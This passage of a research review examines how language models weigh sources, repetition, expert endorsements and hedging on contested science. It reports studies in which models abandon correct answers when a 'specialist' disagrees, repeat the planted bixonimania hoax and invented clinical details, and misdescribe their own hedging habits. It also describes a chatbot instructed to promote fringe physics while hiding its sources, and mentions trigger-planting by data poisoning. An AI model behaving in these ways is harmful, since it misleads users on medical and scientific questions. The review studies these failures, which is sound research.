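Every model preferred a table with a source to one labelled "No source available", even if the source was only a random username. Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above both named individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while an academic title helped only slightly.

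Nothing in these prompts could show which table was right, so the best answer was to leave the question open. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it. The three OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of 1.3% at most. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave it the highest probability, 59% without sources and 46% with them.

### Repeated text and independent sources

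The same study then set a government agency against social media users and varied how the prompt presented the social media side.

| Social media side of the prompt | Average change in preference, in percentage points | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 | Government |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 | Social media |

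The models responded mainly to the text appearing twice, even when the second copy came from the same user and added no new evidence. The first two prompts contain the same evidence, since two users agree in both, so models that counted sources would have responded similarly to them.

Telling a model to weigh the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma 3 model to answer as if it had seen each table only once, and also told it to consider the sources. In a comparison between a table from a government agency and one without a source, the combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 73% of the original preference for the agency.

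The repeated tables were exact copies, so the experiment doesn't show how models would respond to three magnesium comments that make the same claim in different words. Its setup is closer to a search that returns the same thread from two websites. The models also had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and all of them are old.

### Wrong answers endorsed by experts

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions on algebra, law and medicine. They added a line saying, without giving reasons, that one person thought a particular answer was correct, and they varied that person's expertise. For medical questions, the person ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician.

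The effect was clearest in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions right when no answer was endorsed. The table shows the results when the endorsed answer was wrong. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options, so a fall in entropy means the model became more certain.

| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Change in entropy |
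|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 | +0.131 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 | +0.110 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 | −0.261 |

The model became less certain when the wrong answer came from less senior people and more certain when it came from the physician. The entropy figure covers both right and wrong answers, but the model got fewer than one question in five right with the physician's endorsement, so much of the added certainty was probably in wrong answers.

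Other models followed this pattern less closely. Without an endorsement, Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 25.7% of the same questions right, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. A wrong endorsement from a first-year student raised its accuracy by 22 points, and one from a physician lowered it by 17. The model apparently performed poorly when given the question alone, so changes from that baseline are hard to interpret. On another set of medical questions, the physician's wrong endorsement made the model less certain.

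Four of the models were built to reason before answering, but Mammen and colleagues read these models' choices directly from the probabilities of the answer letters. The results therefore don't show how the four would respond to a misleading expert after reasoning.

The researchers also looked for a link between expert labels and expert style. They recorded a model's internal states while it read correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, with no mention of either. They then calculated the average difference between the states for the two styles. Subtracting this difference from the model's internal states made it less susceptible to misleading experts. A professor's title and a professor's way of writing may therefore influence a model partly through the same internal features.

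### Disagreement after a correct answer

A model that changes its answer when an expert disagrees may be correcting a mistake or giving up a correct answer. Tang and Lin (2026) distinguished the two in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. They gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with the text needed to answer it. After the model answered, they asked it to reconsider, told it that another assistant disagreed, or told it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The disagreeing assistant gave only the opposite answer.

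Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate at which the model changes right answers, and *b* the rate at which it changes wrong ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*,

which is positive only if *b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that is right 90% of the time must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Otherwise, reconsidering doesn't improve its accuracy.

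None of the five models in the main experiment met this standard when the specialist disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points. GPT-4o mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers, compared with 10.0% when the disagreement was anonymous. But the expert label did not make every model more likely to abandon correct answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned 10.2% when the other assistant was labeled a specialist and 12.6% when it was anonymous.

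These prompts also contained different amounts of filler text. The cleanest comparison used no filler and attributed the same two-sentence argument to the anonymous assistant or the specialist. The specialist label made GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the opposite answer 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, showed smaller increases, averaging 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). In a separate test without arguments, Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and was the only model whose accuracy did not fall.

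Accuracy could fall a lot when the specialist gave an argument. GPT-4o mini's first answers were right 91.8% of the time. When the specialist argued for the opposite answer, the model corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but also changed 27.7% of its right ones. The net change in accuracy was 0.082 × 0.700 − 0.918 × 0.277, a loss of about 20 percentage points.

Stating that the specialist could be wrong helped. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 7.8% of the time under the original description of the specialist, and 1.4% of the time when the description added "but they may be wrong". Telling models to change an answer only if the supplied text supported the change also helped. When the specialist gave no argument, this instruction reduced harmful changes across three models from 171 to 76. It helped less when the specialist gave an argument.

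To keep the scoring exact, Tang and Lin left out questions whose expert label was "maybe" or "neutral". This would probably have excluded a contested question such as the one about magnesium.

### Confident and hedged phrases

These experiments varied who made a claim, while the older *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) varied the wording. It added one of 50 phrases to trivia questions, so that a model had to complete text such as "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's". GPT-3 was right 40% of the time on average after phrases expressing certainty, and 47% after phrases expressing doubt. Accuracy was lowest after phrases like "We realize it's", which presuppose that the answer is true. Phrases that indicated a source, such as "Wikipedia says it's", improved accuracy on three of the four sets of questions. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap on one of these sets,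 with 79.3% accuracy after emphatic phrases and 82.2% after hedges.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile training collection, which includes the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Expressions of doubt such as "maybe it's" were more common in answers, at 436 per million words compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those answering often used "I think" to be polite. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", only three expressed complete certainty.

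A model given the words "I'm certain it's" may therefore continue as someone who doesn't know the answer would. The counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't train models on text with different proportions. The phrases also introduced the model's own answer rather than another person's claim, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would rely less on a confident magnesium comment than on a hedged one.

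### Questions about things that don't exist

A false claim can also reach a model through the question itself. In 2025, a team led by Mahmud Omar at Mount Sinai in New York gave six models 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. On average, the models treated the invented detail as real and elaborated on it in 66% of their answers. A short warning that the information might be inaccurate lowered that average to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%.

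No web page had described these terms, so the models must have made up the elaborations, presumably from the words in the prompt and what they knew of similar conditions. This makes it harder to interpret any real-world case in which someone plants a false claim on the web and then asks a chatbot about it by name.

### The invention of bixonimania

The best-known case of this kind is bixonimania, an eye condition invented by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team. The condition supposedly comes from the blue light of screens and turns the eyelids pink. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that few of her students understood where a model's information comes from. She wanted an example they could follow from the web to a chatbot's answer.

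The first of two posts on the blogging site Medium appeared on 16 March 2024. Two papers followed on 26 April and 6 May on a preprint server, which hosts research that has not been peer reviewed. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light made people's eyelids 15% pinker, compared with less than 2% in the control group.

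The team planted many signs that the work was fake. The first author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The second paper calls its participants "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. Some participants have skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which goes from I to VI. One of the two papers states that all of it is made up.

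Most of the obvious signs are in the body text, though. The abstract of the second paper omits the fact that the participants are made up. It reports statistically significant results and a probable causal role for blue light, and only the wavelengths and skin types would alert an informed reader. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, including two dated 2023, before the first blog post. A search tool that passed only the title and abstract to a chatbot would have left out the plainest warnings.

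### What the chatbots and a journal repeated

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays chatbot answers that Nature reported in April 2026. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said it was "caused by excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of the questions named the disease, and others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

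Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when a user only described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and talked about screens and blue light. She had thought the blog posts might have some effect, but she hadn't expected the preprints to get through.

The claim also entered the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Patients with more severe discolouration reported more screen time. In discussing possible reasons, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. The journal Cureus published the paper in November 2024 and retracted it on 30 March 2026.

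Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible given how the models in Schuster's tests ranked their sources, but the interview includes no comparison of answers before and after the citation.

Nature published its report on 7 April 2026. Three days later, the server withdrew the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues for "fabricated and non-authentic content", almost two years after posting it. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the report.

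### Training, search or the question

Osmanovic Thunström presents the project mainly as a demonstration of how web text enters training data through Common Crawl, although she also mentions that chatbots now read the web in real time. The dates suggest that the first answers came from search. Developers normally stop collecting pretraining data months before they release a model, so a chatbot answering in April 2024 had very probably not trained on a blog post from mid-March. Another sign is that Copilot was part of the Bing search engine.

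The small amount of text also suggests that the models read the claims at answer time rather than learning them in training. Two blog posts and two preprints are far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple trigger, and the second preprint wasn't online yet in April. But a search for an unusual word can find a single page.

When a question named the disease, the answer could also have come from the question alone, as in the Mount Sinai tests. But when a chatbot produced the name "bixonimania" from a list of symptoms, the name must have come from a web page, its training data or an earlier part of the conversation.

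Answers from 2025 and later are harder to explain. By then developers could have trained models on the preprints and the Cureus paper, and chatbots could still find them through search. Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American didn't report which model versions gave the answers or whether search was switched on. The following tests could have distinguished between these two explanations.

| Test | If the model learned it in training | If it came through search | If the model made it up from the question |
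|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off search and ask what bixonimania is | It still mentions eyelids and blue light | It doesn't know, or guesses | It gives a description, probably of something else |
| Ask an offline model whose data ended before March 2024 | It doesn't know, or guesses | It doesn't know, or guesses | It still gives a description |
| Ask about an equally odd name that nobody has published | It says it doesn't know the name | It finds nothing | It describes that disease too |
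| Take the planted pages down | The answer stays the same until retraining | The answer changes when the search results do | The answer stays the same |

A record of the pages each chatbot retrieved would have been simpler still. For models with open training data, researchers could also search the data for the word "bixonimania". Because the name was new, any match would lead back to the hoax.

The corrections in 2026 fit the search explanation, because a chatbot that looked up the disease after 7 April would have found news stories about the hoax. But developers could also have blocked the claim or changed their instructions to the models. The publicity has made the case hard to repeat, since newer models may learn about the disease and its exposure as a hoax together.

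### How text in the prompt compares with text in training

A single line in a prompt can change answers that took thousands of documents to change in Slocum's training experiments. One sentence about a physician's opinion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 36 points, although such an effect lasts only while the text is in the prompt.

Repetition matters both in training and at answer time, but the text a model reads at answer time may not be deduplicated the way training data is. The model can then read the same post twice and, judging by Schuster's results, give it more weight. A search tool could prevent this by removing duplicates before passing pages to the model.

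Named sources seem to influence models more in a prompt than they did in Slocum's synthetic documents. This may be partly because Schuster's prompts always contained two competing versions, as did most of the training experiments in which the source mattered.

Warnings also work better in a prompt than in training, at least when they are given as an instruction or as part of the prompt's description of the source. In training, a statement that a document was false did little to weaken belief in plausible claims. The bixonimania papers contained a third kind of warning, jokes planted throughout the text, but nobody has shown whether the chatbots read them.

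A chatbot that finds the magnesium thread through search at least retrieves the objection along with the claim. But three of the five comments repeat the first, and most of the models in Schuster's tests chose a side when the evidence couldn't settle the matter. None of these experiments measured whether a model's answer based on such a thread would mention that researchers disagree.

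## Tests of models' confidence on contested science

A model can err by presenting an open scientific question as settled (overconfidence) or a settled one as open (false balance). A model that hedged every sentence would never be overconfident about magnesium, but it would also hedge about whether vaccines cause autism. A good score on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles the other.

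### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it is right. Suppose it gives each of ten claims a probability of 80%. It is calibrated on those claims if eight are true, and overconfident if only five are.

The Brier score measures the same thing as a single number:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − θᵢ)²,

where *N* is the number of claims, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to claim *i*, and θᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. With eight true claims out of ten, the score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. With five, it is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34. A model that answered 50% every time would score 0.25 in both cases, so the overconfident model does worse than one that knows nothing.

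The Brier score also reflects discrimination, which is whether true claims get higher probabilities than false ones. A model that gives every true claim 30% and every false claim 10% separates them perfectly. But if half the claims are true, its score is 0.25, because its probabilities for the true claims are far too low.

### Questions without an answer key

Nobody knows the value of θ for the magnesium question, so researchers need something else to compare the model's answers with. They could wait until the question is settled, but questions that get settled quickly are probably not typical of contested ones.

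One option is to compare a model's answers with the spread of expert opinion. Suppose that 45 of 100 sleep researchers think magnesium probably helps, 35 think the evidence is inconclusive, and 20 think it probably doesn't help. A model asked 100 times in different wordings gives these answers 90, 5 and 5 times. Half the sum of the differences is (45 + 30 + 15)/2 = 45, so 45 of the 100 answers would have to change to match the experts. Even a model that matched them perfectly could give a firm "yes" to 45 users and a firm "no" to 20 others, and all 65 would get an overconfident answer. It is safer to ask the model to estimate how expert opinion is divided.

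Published confidence ratings avoid this problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, rates its confidence in many of its findings from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength and consistency of the evidence. Researchers can remove the rating from a finding, ask a model to supply one, and count how many steps it is above or below the panel's. A model whose ratings are too high on average is overconfident by the panel's standard. However, the panel's reports are public, so a model may remember the ratings. Findings published after its training data ends would make a fairer test. Few fields have such ratings.

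### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can also ask a model about a single experiment instead of the general question, because an experiment has a result even when experts disagree about what it means. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, the researchers hid the result of the experiment that tested it, showed a model up to 16 results from other experiments, such as ones on related drugs or cells, and asked how likely the hidden result was to support the hypothesis.

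Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were fairly good at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Given one of each, Claude Opus 5 would rank the supported one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-sol about 74%. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Like the model in the earlier example, they mostly gave probabilities that were too low.

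Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, although giving a true hypothesis a probability of 10% is a fairly confident wrong answer rather than a hedge. The test may be partly responsible, because the researchers selected hypotheses so that exactly half were supported. A model that assumes most drugs don't affect most genes would therefore start from too low a probability. When told to start from 50%, the models were slightly better calibrated but worse at ranking.

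The models also overreacted to each new piece of evidence. The largest overreaction came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, answering without reasoning first. It changed its odds by about eight times too much on a logarithmic scale, so when a result led it to raise its odds tenfold, the outcomes justified raising them by only about a third. The two frontier models overreacted less, but neither was calibrated in this respect. Models also sometimes disagreed with biologists about which evidence mattered. For example, they gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work in the same way.

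This is the most direct test of whether models can weigh scientific evidence, but it has some limits. The results withheld from the prompt were already published, so the models may have trained on some of them. The evidence consisted of short, structured summaries, with no arguments or confident tone. For magnesium, researchers could ask models to predict the result of an unpublished trial from earlier ones, with and without the forum thread in the prompt. If the thread moved the prediction more than its content justified, the error would be measurable even though the general question is still open.

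### Reports based on conflicting sources

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acknowledge disagreement between their sources. In the test, a language model splits a report into single claims and compares each with every source. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it.

If four web pages say that magnesium improves sleep and a fifth disputes it, the claim "magnesium improves sleep" is in conflict. The claim "some trials found an effect and others did not" is not in conflict, because a source counts as supporting a claim even if it backs only part of it. Reports that describe the disagreement should therefore get lower (better) scores.

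The researchers gave three models web pages that disagreed about each of 100 controversial questions. They asked the models for a three-paragraph report on each question's main subject and varied the instructions. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

| Instructions | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of disagreement | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
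| Be cautious, hedge and acknowledge conflicts | 50.4% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Detailed rules for hedging and naming sources | 50.2% | 51.2% | 55.8% |

In about half of their claims, the models ignored a source that contradicted the claim, and telling them to hedge hardly helped. A second score measures what share of the relevant sources contradict each claim. For GPT-5.4 Mini without special instructions, the average over all claims was 14.6%. Since only about half the claims were contradicted by any source, contradicting sources made up at most about 28% of the relevant sources for those claims on average. So the model's claims mostly agreed with the majority of its sources, as they presumably would if four pages favoured magnesium and one opposed it.

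The scores may make the models look worse than they were. If a report includes the statements "A found an effect" and "B found none", the method may count these as two one-sided claims, even though the report as a whole is balanced. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason the detailed rules didn't work better.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) found a similar pattern in a Qwen model faced with competing answers. Of 1,443 responses, 70% simply gave a decision, 10.9% acknowledged a conflict, and only eight left the matter unresolved. Another model labeled the responses, and the researchers checked some of the labels by hand.

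ConflictScore treats all sources as equally good, which is reasonable for some contested questions but not for settled ones. Suppose a search about vaccines and autism returns nine medical sites and one anti-vaccine blog. A firm statement that vaccines don't cause autism would then count as in conflict, and a model could improve its score by creating false balance, giving the blog some credit.

The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't account for how reliable a source is. In another experiment, they told models about conflicts between their sources and had them answer a second time multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. But in one case, a model that had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages supported it.

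### Answers without any hedging words

A simpler approach is to count how often a model hedges on questions known to be contested. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used this as one test of a method for finding patterns in models' behaviour. A Gemini model looked for topics on which GPT-4o mini, now an old model, was overconfident. The Gemini model asked it ordinary questions, for example about nutrition or the causes of historical events, and a program checked each answer against a list of hedging words.

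A topic counted as a pattern if significantly more than 33% of the answers contained no hedging word. The method used 600 questions per run and found 12.0 patterns on average, of which 11.7 held up when the researchers tested each on 100 new questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits produced 7.5 supposed patterns per run, of which fewer than one held up. A model's own account of when it hedges is therefore poor evidence of when it actually does.

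The result doesn't show how often GPT-4o mini is overconfident in general, because the search targeted topics with few hedges and only showed that the rate was above 33%, a threshold the researchers had assumed. A word count is also a crude measure. An answer that describes two rival theories may contain no word on the list, while a long, one-sided answer passes if it contains a single "may". Since this test covered only controversial topics, a model that hedged about everything would have passed.

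### Whether hedges reflect a model's own uncertainty

A hedge is useful to a reader only if it appears when the model is less sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges follow this pattern in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. For example, if two of ten further answers contradict the first, the model's confidence in the first answer is 80%.

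The researchers calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given hedge, such as "I think" or "it is likely". This accounts for models that use hedges differently from people. A model might write "perhaps" when it is nearly certain, and the word would still be informative if the model always used it that way.

The table shows how far each hedge's average confidence was from the model's actual confidence on new questions, and whether the hedges kept the same order across sets of questions. A ranking agreement of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means there was no relationship. The original ranking treats plain statements as another kind of hedge.

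| Model | Error, same kind of question | Error, other kinds | Ranking agreement | Agreement without plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Most of these models, with the exception of Qwen3-1.7B, distinguished fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging, but much less consistently between one hedge and another. Average confidence also differed little between hedges. For GPT-5, a hedge's average confidence on one set of questions differed from the model's confidence on other sets by 0.26, compared with 0.11 on the same set. So "it is likely" may indicate a different level of confidence in an answer about medicine than in one about geography.

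This measure of confidence does not show whether the model is right. A model that had learned the magnesium claim from hundreds of posts might repeat it every time, and so have an internal confidence of 100%, even if the claim were false.

A hedge can express the speaker's own uncertainty ("I'm not sure whether magnesium helps") or disagreement in the field ("researchers disagree about magnesium"). A well-informed model should assign high confidence to the second statement. Matching a model's hedges to its internal confidence would therefore help with facts it has learned imperfectly, but wouldn't by itself make it report scientific disputes.

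### Sceptical users and settled science

On settled questions, the concern is that a model will back down from the science when a user doubts it. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon asked the same questions with neutral wording, with signs of concern, and with mild or strong scepticism, and collected 135,000 answers.

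The models did not respond to users' scepticism with false balance. On the climate questions, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of phrases asserting the scientific consensus nearly tripled under strong scepticism, from 0.066 to 0.185. The rate rose by 0.054 in Qwen2.5 7B and hardly changed in Mistral 7B. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to check that the increase was more than a change in style, and rated the answer to the sceptical user as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

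When a sceptical user repeated a vaccine myth, Llama's rate of consensus phrases fell by 0.050, whereas it had risen by 0.133 for climate myths. Qwen did not show this reversal. The measure counts phrases, and the judge's scores for false balance generally stayed close to zero, so the lower rate doesn't mean that Llama accepted the vaccine myths. Still, a test on climate change alone would have given too favourable a picture.

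After five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly. These changes largely offset each other, so its average hardly moved.

Cheon also looked for signs of the user's scepticism in the models' internal states. A simple classifier could use these states to distinguish neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but with only 72% accuracy in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because it largely failed to register the user's doubts. Cheon tried to confirm the role of these states by changing them in Llama, but the result was not statistically significant.

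All three models are old and much smaller than today's leading chatbots. The study also covers only what users write in the conversation, not what models learned in training. It shows that false balance isn't an automatic response to a doubtful user, but not what would happen if a search returned pages of well-written doubts about vaccines.

### A chatbot told to trust fringe physics

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) changed what a chatbot treats as authoritative. They call this "malignment", which means using the tools for adjusting a model's answers to promote disputed views rather than keep out harmful ones.

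The researchers built two custom versions of ChatGPT from GPT-5.1. One received ten papers about gravitational waves and the other ten about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. All the papers came from viXra, an archive for alternative views that mainstream physicists largely ignore. The researchers instructed the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per topic.

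Two physicists then marked the answers to 11 questions, giving each a score out of ten. On gravitational waves, the ordinary chatbot averaged 7.9 and the altered one 1.4. In the altered chatbot's answers, detectors had recorded real signals, but these were not ripples in spacetime. The other altered chatbot's answer was that the fine-structure constant follows from deeper laws, and it listed ten different derivations as if they supported one another.

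The first of these errors contradicts settled science, while the second treats an open question as settled. The physicists' own answer to whether a deeper law explains the constant was "we don't know yet". The ordinary chatbot replied that nobody has explained it, but that it can probably be derived from a deeper theory. One physicist scored this reply 6 and the other 10, the largest disagreement over any of the ordinary chatbot's answers. This may be chance, since there was only one such question, but it shows why contested questions are hard even for experts to mark.

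The study shows that a misleading chatbot is easy to build. It is weak evidence about the effect of forum text, because nobody retrained the model and its instructions were to treat the papers as true. The researchers didn't test a version that had the papers but not these instructions, so the effect of the papers can't be separated from the effect of the instructions. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and questions. The researchers believe that non-specialists would find the answers convincing, but they did not test this.

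### Web text or later training

A model's overconfidence about magnesium may not come from the web, because developers' later training also changes how models express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared older models at several stages of training, asking them to answer multiple-choice questions and say how certain they were. Base models, which have only been pretrained, used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models trained on human feedback did the opposite. In the GPT-3 family, a version trained on instructions but not on feedback still hedged more, which suggests that the feedback caused the change.

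The researchers then examined an open reward model, which predicts human ratings during this training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters penalised doubt without rewarding emphatic certainty.

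Removing hedges matters because readers take plain statements as confident. In a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

These results make it hard to attribute a model's confident tone to confident forum posts, because the base models, which were trained on web text, hedged more than the finished models. More frequent hedging can still be misplaced, though, and the study didn't cover contested science. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have changed their methods since. Training after the base stage can also improve calibration. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Brier score as its reward, and its predictions became much better calibrated.

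Comparing a base model with its finished version can show how much later training changed the answers, but not why the base model leaned towards a claim. To find that out, researchers would also have to vary the web text. They could train two copies of an open base model, one with unsourced posts about magnesium and one without, then put both through the same later training. The figures below, which are invented, give the share of answers that state the magnesium claim without mentioning any doubt.

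| Training text | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the posts | 20% | 60% |
| With the posts | 30% | 85% |

In this example, the posts add 10 percentage points in the base model and 25 in the finished model. Later training adds 40 points even without the posts, so it would be the larger cause. The posts' extra 15 points in the finished model arise only when the two are combined, perhaps because later training turns a slight leaning into a flat statement.

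The researchers should also measure each model's credence, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as Hofweber and colleagues propose. If later training removed the hedges but left the credence unchanged, it would have changed how the model expresses the claim but not how strongly the model leans towards it. The prompts would need care because a base model continues a text instead of following instructions. If a question were laid out like a forum thread, the base model could produce a forum-style answer and the finished model an assistant's answer, so the difference would partly be due to the prompt's format.
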